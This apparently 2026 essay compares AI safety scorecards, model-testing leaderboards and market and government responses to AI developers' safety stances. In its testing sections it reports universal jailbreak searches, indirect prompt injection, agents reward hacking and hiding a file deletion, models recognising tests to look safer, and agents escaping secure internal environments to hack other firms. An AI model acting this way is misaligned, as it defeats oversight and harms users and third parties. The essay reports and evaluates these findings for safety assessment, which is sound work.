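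The correction weakens one of the study's conclusions. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance scores are low because companies haven't adopted good practices that already exist, while better risk analysis may need methods that nobody has invented yet. With the corrected figure of 39%, the gap between the median and the ceiling in risk analysis would be 22 points instead of 11. Companies could therefore improve their risk analysis more than the study suggests by copying existing practices, though still less than they could improve governance, where the gap is 55 points.

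The ceiling is encouraging for anyone hoping for a race to the top, because every provision in it already appears in some company's published framework. Rivals can't easily claim that nobody could promise them. But it doesn't prove that one company could keep all those promises at once. Each company has presumably chosen the provisions that suit it, and none has taken on the full set. Some provisions would also be hard for other companies to copy, such as Anthropic's trust, which depends on the company's unusual legal structure.

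Companies outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had the best mark on 24 of the 65 criteria. The leaders may have something to learn from them, but as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company far from the frontier may also find it easier to make ambitious promises because it is under less pressure to carry them out. Scoring errors also raise the ceiling. If SaferAI is sometimes a little too generous and sometimes a little too harsh, the highest of twelve marks will tend to be one of the generous ones.

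### Why two leaders fell in 2025

SaferAI published its second round of ratings in July 2025. TIME reported that Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower than in October 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place.

In 2024 SaferAI considered all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research papers, but in 2025 it considered only the framework. It made the change because a framework is a continuing commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. It also thought that counting every document favoured companies that publish a lot. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published the most safety research of the companies in the AI Safety Index, so they probably had the most to lose from the change.

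The scale also changed, from a grade out of five to a percentage. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes the earlier system, in which a company needed more than 4 out of 5 for "strong" risk management, and none came close. The fall in the two companies' scores is not good evidence that either had become less careful, though their frameworks may have had weaknesses in 2025.

Scores after July 2025 are easier to compare because the method stayed the same. xAI's score fell from 18% to 16% after its August revision. Google DeepMind replaced its framework in September and lost marks on several criteria, but its total in the March 2026 version of the study was still 20%. Either it gained marks elsewhere or the lost marks had too little weight to change the total.

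The March 2026 scores also cover Anthropic's policy of May 2025, not the version that replaced it in February 2026. Anthropic received 50% for its promise to pause, a criterion worth 3.25% of the total. If SaferAI cut that mark to zero, Anthropic would lose only about 1.6 points, which would put it just behind OpenAI but would hardly reflect the size of the policy change.

### What the scores leave out

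SaferAI grades companies on their promises, so a company can score well and then break them. xAI committed in its framework to share test results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card. As with the AI Safety Index, a company that has good practices but says little about them scores too low.

The criteria also give credit for having a procedure, even a bad one. A developer can score well by defining a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or by promising to hire an auditor who turns out to be incompetent. The criterion on test frequency has a milder version of this problem. Anthropic reduced its commitment in 2024 when it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, but SaferAI gives six months as an example of a suitable interval.

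Four researchers scored or reviewed the frameworks, and they published their quotations and reasoning so that readers could disagree. The scores still depend partly on judgement, and some are inconsistent. G42's promise of internal audits scores 10% in one passage of the study, 25% in another and 50% in the detailed table. Using the highest of these instead of the lowest would change G42's total by only one point, but Meta and Google DeepMind are also only one point apart.

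SaferAI helped write G42's framework and discloses this in the study. G42 then came third, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. Its framework may be better because risk management specialists worked on it, but the result also shows how much a company can gain when the people who score its document help write it. G42 has the highest score for a management risk committee and for outside audits, but leaving G42 out would lower the peer ceiling by less than two points.

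### Scoring a wider range of conduct

On his website AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman assessed companies on more than their frameworks. He listed actions that companies could take to make catastrophe less likely, grouped them into weighted categories and scored what each company had done. In the July 2025 version, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17% and Meta 5%.

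The companies' category scores differ in ways that their total scores don't show. For planning, which includes preparing for dangerous abilities to arrive soon, Google DeepMind got 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%. For sharing information about risks, OpenAI got 32% and Google DeepMind 13%. Meta got 0% in both categories.

Stein-Perlman said of his own scores in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers", though he thought they were much better than nothing. He mostly saw the site as a collection of information. In the discussion of his 2024 launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he had said that the project was not on track to get attention, which may be part of the reason updates to the site later stopped.

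### Scoring openness

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators to measure how much companies disclose about their models. The December 2025 edition covered 13 companies, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies were most secretive about the data and computing power used for training.

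Like SaferAI, the Stanford team changed its test between rounds. The 2025 edition added new indicators, made some old ones stricter, and included more companies, such as xAI and DeepSeek. These changes account for an unknown part of the fall. But adding companies doesn't lower the scores of those already rated, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Stricter indicators probably contributed to these drops, but most likely both companies also disclosed less.

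Openness is also different from safety. Fortune (2023) reported that Hugging Face came second in the first edition, with 53 points for its model BLOOMZ, although it scored zero on both risks and mitigations. Anthropic got 36, slightly below average, a month after publishing the first safety framework.

### Checking whether companies kept a promise

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to compare promises with conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and watermarks. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of each. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%, and the average was 53%.

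Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The researchers gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, so a zero doesn't show that a company left its models unprotected. It may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. The commitment also hardly suited some of the companies, which mostly didn't develop models. Wang and colleagues recommend fitting future commitments to each kind of company, defining what would count as meeting them, and requiring companies to report publicly on their actions.

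Yes-or-no scoring leaves less room for disagreement than SaferAI's scale, but it loses more information. On the indicator for advancing AI safety research, for example, a company with a modest research programme can get the same point as one that has published dozens of papers.

### Where the scorecards disagree

Three of the scorecards graded the same leading companies in July 2025. The grades in the middle columns come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

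| Company | SaferAI | AI Safety Index, frameworks only | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C | C+ | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C | 17% |
| Meta | 22% | D+ | D | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | D+ | C- | 21% |

All three put Anthropic first, but they disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI had Meta slightly ahead, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind about four times Meta's score. Most of this disagreement is about what to measure. When the Institute's reviewers considered frameworks alone, they gave the two companies the same grade, much as SaferAI did. Google DeepMind pulled ahead only when graders looked at other things. (The agreement on frameworks is weaker evidence than it seems if the reviewers were already using SaferAI's criteria, as they were in 2026.)

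Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework is more explicit about how its models could cause harm and how it will monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. Even when only frameworks are scored, the ranking depends on how the dimensions are weighted. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the March 2026 total and the other dimensions for 20% each, Google DeepMind would score 21.6% and Meta 21%.

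Each scorecard rewards different improvements. Google DeepMind could raise its SaferAI score by about 1.4 points by setting up a management risk committee like G42's and describing it in its framework. If it instead produced complete evidence that its methods would keep a misaligned model under control, it would gain about 1.35 points on the criterion for such evidence. A company that cared only about its score would choose the committee, because that would take a reorganisation, whereas the evidence would require solving one of the hardest problems in AI safety.

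Meta could truthfully tell customers that SaferAI ranks its framework above Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind could reply by citing its result from AI Lab Watch. Companies can less easily dismiss a weakness that several graders find independently. SaferAI gave Meta 10% for its description of how it protects its models from theft, and Wang and colleagues gave it 0% on the same subject. Meta's security may be better than it has disclosed, but the company would have to publish more about it to improve either score.

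## Rankings based on testing the models

A company can raise its SaferAI score by adding a paragraph to its framework. In 2026 several organisations published rankings based on tests of the models themselves, so a company has to change its product to move up. In July FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ranked four leading models by how hard it was to defeat their safeguards. On December 1 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced a safety index in *Toward a safer future* (2026).

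FAR.AI wanted a shared test because developers had described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with their previous one, according to its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Customers could tell from these comparisons whether a model had improved, but not whether a rival's was better.

Companies get no credit in a test like this for promises they haven't kept. But the result depends heavily on which behaviour the tester chooses and how closely the test resembles real use.

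### The price of defeating a model's safeguards

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The areas were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The team made 1,000 attacks by randomly combining known components, and an experienced tester designed 500 more. They first tried each attack on 8 requests per area. Attacks that worked at least half the time went on to 24 new requests, and those that passed again went on to the full set of 72.

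| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

About one random attack in 16 worked on Grok and one in 56 on Gemini. The prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend. When Timm and colleagues estimated the cost in other ways, the prices changed but the models' ranking did not.

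A model that scores zero may still have universal jailbreaks. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. But FAR.AI's ingredients can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so as many as 300,000 working attacks could remain. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood FAR.AI's attacks.

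The counts for Gemini and Grok are probably too low. FAR.AI used software to grade the answers, and people who reviewed 600 of them found that it had missed about 24% of the successful attacks and counted about 2% of the failures as successes. The graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was accurate. The ranking therefore measures how easily safeguards fail more than how much damage someone could do with the answers.

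### A minimum built from rivals' defences

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from GovAI, observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare. FAR.AI proposes its Minimal Standard for Safeguards to address this. A model meets the Standard if no known or easily found attack of the kinds the Standard covers can reliably get the model to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Failing the Standard shows that attackers can get past a model's safeguards in ways that competitors already know how to prevent, though a model that meets it may still be insecure.

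The Standard requires only defences that other developers have described publicly and already use in their products, so it is useful for getting companies to copy each other. The Standard is harder to dismiss than SaferAI's peer ceiling, which combines promises from different companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI each already sell a model that withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test.

A standard based on existing practice can't require anything that no developer has managed yet. A company might also do just enough to pass. FAR.AI plans to raise the Standard as attacks and defences improve, but how far it can do so will depend on whether the leading companies keep investing.

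The results also show that developers don't always follow a good example. Timm and colleagues trace the strongest defences to systems that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Google DeepMind and xAI had about a year to learn from these systems before FAR.AI ran its tests, but both still had serious gaps.

The clearest case of companies fixing flaws that FAR.AI found came before the ranking existed. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI discovered critical flaws in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce the risks. At xAI, the expert attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did as badly or worse in the other four areas. The leaderboard can't have prompted the improvement in biology, because xAI released Grok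 4.5 before FAR.AI published anything. But FAR.AI sent the companies its uncensored report before publication, so Google DeepMind and xAI had the details they needed to begin repairs.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's tracker covers 17 benchmarks. The one that attracted the most attention measures reward hacking, in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) finds a way to appear successful without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

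Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios to measure how often they cheated, running each variant of a scenario five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and the seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs. Four models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

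Small differences between these figures mean little. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and the top of that range is just below the 8.0% for Google's best model, Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is far too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

Google's models differ from one another more than most of the companies do. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and the other Gemini 4 models fell between them, at up to 19.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5 and more often than Gemini 4 Neon. A single grade for each company hides these differences. A customer who chose Gemini 3.8 Flash because Google DeepMind had a respectable grade would get the agent that cheated most often in the test.

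### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

A model that refused every request would be very hard to misuse but also useless, so the Artificial Analysis Safety Index tests models on both harmful and harmless requests about the same subjects. Its score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the first. The index covers 56 models and uses five evaluations, one of which tests whether models still refuse when users try common tricks.

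Suppose a ranking counted refusing harmful requests twice as much as answering harmless ones (these weights are invented). A model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 90, and so would one that refused every harmful request but answered only 70% of harmless ones. A hospital and a company worried about terrorism might reasonably choose different models, so they would need to see both rates as well as the combined score.

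Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction, child abuse and cyberattacks. It left out bias and manipulation, where the right response is more a matter of judgement. It tests open-weight models without separate safety filters, but tests private models through their developers' own services. This is a fair measure of what an attacker could get, since someone who downloads a model can leave out the filters. It is a weaker measure of how safe an open-weight model is when a careful company runs it with filters.

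### Rankings change with the behaviour tested

Google moves from near the bottom to the top on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Attackers had a 2.3% chance of taking over Gemini 4 Argon within 15 different attacks, and a 2.5% chance with Gemini 4 Carbon, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a translation of a TechCrunch report. Claude models were close behind. The most vulnerable models were Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 94.3%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, at 64.7%.

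Yet Kimi came second of 15 in a safety ranking of open-weight models that the testing platform Arena released two days later. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one to every model five times. Kimi complied in 8.4% of runs, compared with an average of about 15%. It seems fairly good at refusing a user who openly asks for something harmful, but poor at noticing instructions that someone else has planted.

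Results also depend on how many attempts a tester allows. The worst model in Arena's ranking, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs, but on 68.3% of requests it complied at least once in five tries. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5% of cases a model eventually refused but had already taken some action, so a tester who graded only the final answers would miss some harm.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured cheating, during cybersecurity tests, and the leaders look worse in its results. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about prohibited actions and then carrying them out. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its figures as minimum estimates because the detection software may have missed some cheating. The results may differ from Gray Swan's because OpenAI improved its models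 before Gray Swan tested GPT-6.2, or because cybersecurity tasks lead agents to cheat more than ordinary work does.

### The same order as the document scorecards

Despite these differences, the tests put the largest American developers in much the same order as the scorecards based mainly on documents.

| Company | SaferAI, frameworks | AI Safety Index | FAR.AI, random jailbreaks | Gray Swan, cheating |
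|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | 0 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | 0 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 18 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| xAI | 16% | F | 63 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

This is some evidence that companies with good documents also have good safeguards, but it is weak, because a random order of four companies would fit FAR.AI's result one time in 12. It also doesn't show that writing a better framework makes a model safer, since companies with more committed staff may do better at both.

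Tests add the most information when companies score similarly on their documents. SaferAI scored Google DeepMind's framework only four points above xAI's, but Gray Swan found a large difference between the two companies' newest models. The comparison also depends on the test. Grok matched or beat Gemini on the benchmarks in the AI Safety Index, but FAR.AI found more than three times as many random jailbreaks for Grok as for Gemini.

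### Models that recognise a test

A test can mislead if the model knows it is being tested. According to *AI safety*, from the news digest AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness".

A model's ability to recognise tests could reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A cheats on 20% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and never cheats on those. If it cheats at its usual rate on the other tests, its measured cheating rate will be 4%. Agent B never recognises a test and cheats on 5% of both tests and real tasks. A would rank above B, although it cheats four times as often in real use. If more capable models are better at spotting tests, this distortion will tend to favour the most advanced developers.

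Evaluation awareness is probably less of a problem for FAR.AI's ranking than for Gray Swan's cheating test. If a model refuses a tester's message because it looks suspicious, it should also refuse the same message from a criminal. Awareness could even make a model look worse, if the model helps because it assumes that nobody will use the answer. A cheating test has to show how an agent behaves when it thinks it is doing ordinary work, and an artificial task may not reveal that. Using real material, as Arena did with its requests, should make tests harder to recognise.

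### Training for the test

Developers can also learn what a test contains and train their models to pass it. The Artificial Analysis index is the most exposed to this of the three rankings, since four of its five evaluations are public. Gray Swan keeps its test items private and collects new attacks through public competitions, which have paid more than $1 million in prizes.

FAR.AI wants developers to prepare for the attacks in its Standard. This is much more useful if their defences also stop similar attacks than if they block only the versions FAR.AI tried. Testers therefore need to keep producing new tests, which is becoming harder. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that good security benchmarks are becoming too expensive to build, and that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before release.

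### Ties between testers and developers

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for its public tests itself, keeps control of the results and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection even though Nvidia is developing 12 new benchmarks with Gray Swan. OpenAI's models came first on cheating, and Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. This doesn't show that the result is wrong, and Gray Swan publishes its data, but it would be valuable for a tester with no link to OpenAI to repeat the test.

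FAR.AI had helped OpenAI and Anthropic repair their safeguards before the two companies topped its leaderboard. Finding flaws so that companies can fix them is a good use of an outside tester, but the work may also have taught the two companies what FAR.AI looks for. Artificial Analysis drew up its list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, and its partners, some of which build models themselves, helped identify which harms the index should cover first.

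Written rules may not cover every conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, for leaving out recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that testers may be lenient because they want developers to invite them back. That pressure should be weaker when testers can buy access to a released product like any other customer, but those that sell services to developers could still lose business.

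### What happens inside the company

None of these rankings covers how a company uses its models before release or makes decisions about them. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how, in the summer of 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's products had held up best in FAR.AI's test.

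Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as whether the company monitors every internal use and how it responds to anything worrying. Apollo, which tests AI models, wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. These evaluators could learn far more than someone testing the public product, but they would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the company because it would decide whom to let in.

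## Whether customers, staff, investors and governments reward safety

A company gains from a good safety grade only if somebody treats it better as a result. Customers can buy its products, researchers can work for it, investors can fund it on easier terms, and governments can give it contracts. But each group has its own idea of safety, often one that has little to do with the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address. In the most informative episode so far, a dispute in early 2026, the US government punished Anthropic for a stance that seemed to win it users.

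### Customers and the safety they can feel

Customers have good reason to pay more for a model that doesn't invent figures or leak their files, but much less reason to pay for protection against catastrophes, which would mostly harm other people. Suppose a developer with 10 million customers could add a safeguard that costs $100 million a year, or $10 per customer, and reduces the expected damage from catastrophes by $1 billion a year, ten times its cost. If the damage would fall evenly on 8 billion people, each customer would gain only 12.5 cents a year. A purely selfish customer would refuse to pay $10 for that, even if a perfect rating proved that the safeguard worked.

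Some customers may be willing to pay more for a model that is safer for other people. An experiment could measure this by offering buyers the same model at different prices and with different safety grades. Sales figures are a poor substitute because competing models differ in many ways besides price and safety.

Anthropic had just come first in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, with a C+, but Mowshowitz thought it had a weak third quarter of 2026 compared with OpenAI and others. Revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was slow by Anthropic's standards. He put this down mainly to a strong new model from OpenAI, users' dislike of several recent Claude models, and problems with data retention (how long a developer keeps what customers send it) for Claude Fable. This is one commentator's reading, and he mentions that some people blame the season instead. If he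 is right, customers cared about quality and privacy, and Anthropic's safety grade did little to make up for its problems with either.

The two kinds of safety can also conflict over data retention. A developer that keeps records of conversations can search them for signs of misuse, which protects the public, but a customer with confidential files would rather the developer kept no records.

Business buyers could use the ratings. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends using the Index to judge how a supplier governs itself, but not to rank products, because a good grade doesn't show how a model will resist attacks in a particular company's systems. It advises purchasing teams to ask for current test results, incident procedures and an explanation of any important change to a developer's safety commitments. A buyer following that last recommendation would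 have had reason to ask Anthropic for such an explanation in 2026. A trade magazine's advice is not evidence that buyers follow it. A government purchasing rule with a minimum grade, or an insurance discount for companies with good grades, would be much better evidence of demand.

Insurers have a financial reason to judge AI developers' safety accurately, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk, but they may not be able to cover catastrophic risks. In its October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. An insurer that caps its payout has no financial reason to care about damage beyond the cap, so its prices would encourage developers to prevent ordinary accidents more than disasters.

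### Staff

Of these groups, researchers probably care most about catastrophic risk, and they can judge better than customers whether an employer takes it seriously. The evidence that safety attracts them is mostly anecdotal, including Amodei's stories about recruits. The State of AI, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes an employee named Coxon who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and later resigned. He thought the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

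One resignation can't show how common this is. Companies know how many candidates accept their offers and how many safety researchers leave each year, and those numbers would be far more useful than individual stories. Even then, pay would complicate the comparison. A researcher who joined Anthropic in early 2026 may have cared about safety, but the company was also one of the fastest-growing in the world.

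A company's reputation for safety could also weaken safety efforts at its rivals. If the researchers who worry most about AI all join the company with the best grade, its rivals lose the people who would have argued for copying it. This loss could be serious if Karnofsky is right about how much committed employees matter. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so there may be few people there who could use a bad grade to argue for change.

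Staff also need some authority. The Institute advises OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's employees seem to have more formal power than most, since Mowshowitz reads the securities filing to mean that they and the founders can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That power may not make the company safer, because employees whose wealth is tied to its growth could dislike a long pause as much as any outside investor would.

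### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic supplied the US military before the dispute. It had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contract still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the main dates from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

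The next day President Trump attacked Anthropic as a "Radical Left AI company" and the company lost its contract, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires* puts the contract's value at up to $200 million. Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that critics think the agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic therefore lost a customer by refusing, and its refusal did not clearly prevent the uses it objected to.

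Anthropic had more at stake than the contract, whose full value was about 4% of the $4.8 billion in revenue that the company reportedly earned in the first quarter (Augment, *Anthropic's S-1*). On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using it. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* describes a fear that Anthropic would become "an industry pariah" and lose customers outside defence.

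Anthropic sued, and two courts considering parallel designations reached opposite conclusions.

- **March 26:** Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the government's action.
- **April 8:** A federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation before it, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).
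- **August 27:** Lin ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic.
- **September 25:** The appeals court upheld its designation by two votes to one.
- **October 13:** Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition it argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

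Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, lawyers at Blank Rome have told contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

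The judges disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin thought it wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the administration (Fortune, 2026). She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which would be strange if it feared sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported regulation. The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

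If Lin is right, the government punished Anthropic for its opinions about AI, whereas the majority's view is that the government acted as a customer rejecting a product that might not follow orders. The majority's explanation is more ordinary but hardly more encouraging for a race to the top, because it means the customer saw a safeguard as a defect. Either way, Anthropic's rivals had a strong reason not to copy its restrictions.

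#### Other government pressure

The government has also restricted AI models presumably because of how capable they were, rather than because their developers were cautious. In June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying, and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The Future of Life Institute says that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, which would mean that the two companies with the best safety grades both faced restrictions.

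Orders like these could still make developers more careful, because they are a much greater threat than a lower grade in a public safety rating. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. He meant this as a criticism, since he thought it would have a chilling effect on research.

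Anthropic expects its public positions to keep causing it trouble. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the consequences the company described to investors, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic also said it expected to continue its political advocacy.

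### What the surge in downloads can and cannot show

While the Pentagon was cutting Anthropic off, many consumers were trying Claude for the first time. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower. The US figures below are changes from the day before.

| | Friday, February 27 | Saturday, February 28 |
|---|---|---|
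| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% |
| Claude subscription revenue in the app | +28% | +25% |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% |

Claude's daily downloads roughly doubled in two days, and on Saturday it became the most popular app in Apple's US store. The number of people deleting ChatGPT nearly quadrupled that day, and one-star reviews of it rose by 775%. On March 2 Claude had about 149,000 downloads and ChatGPT 124,000, according to estimates by the firm Appfigures quoted in ChatAI's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention*. Subscription revenue also rose, which is the most impressive of these changes because it means some people were paying and not just looking.

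Claude had been growing quickly before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, though. It climbed about 100 places in Apple's rankings between January 28 and February 22. Similarweb estimates quoted by ChatAI show Claude with about 5 million daily users at the start of February and 11.3 million on March 2. Lee's daily growth rates for February 27 to March 2 compound to about 40%, so Claude would have had around 8 million daily users on February 26. On this rough estimate, which combines two firms' data and mixes US with global growth, about half of the increase came before the refusal.

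The percentages also make the damage to ChatGPT look larger than it was. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so Claude could double its downloads without taking many users from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell only 2% from the previous week, although visits to its website fell 17%. Worldwide, its daily users rose 3% on Monday, March 2.

It is also unclear from the figures why people switched. Some may have admired Anthropic, and others may have been angry with OpenAI or just seen Claude in the news. Google's Gemini was not involved in the dispute, but its US downloads also rose by 9%, compared with a usual daily increase of 2%. Anthropic had also recently made switching easier by letting people import what another chatbot remembered about them.

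The timing raises a more serious doubt about what kind of safety these users were rewarding. On February 24, the day Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's revised safety framework took effect, dropping the company's general promise to pause. A few days later, Claude was the country's most downloaded app. Most new users had probably never heard of the promise, and those who had didn't stop the surge.

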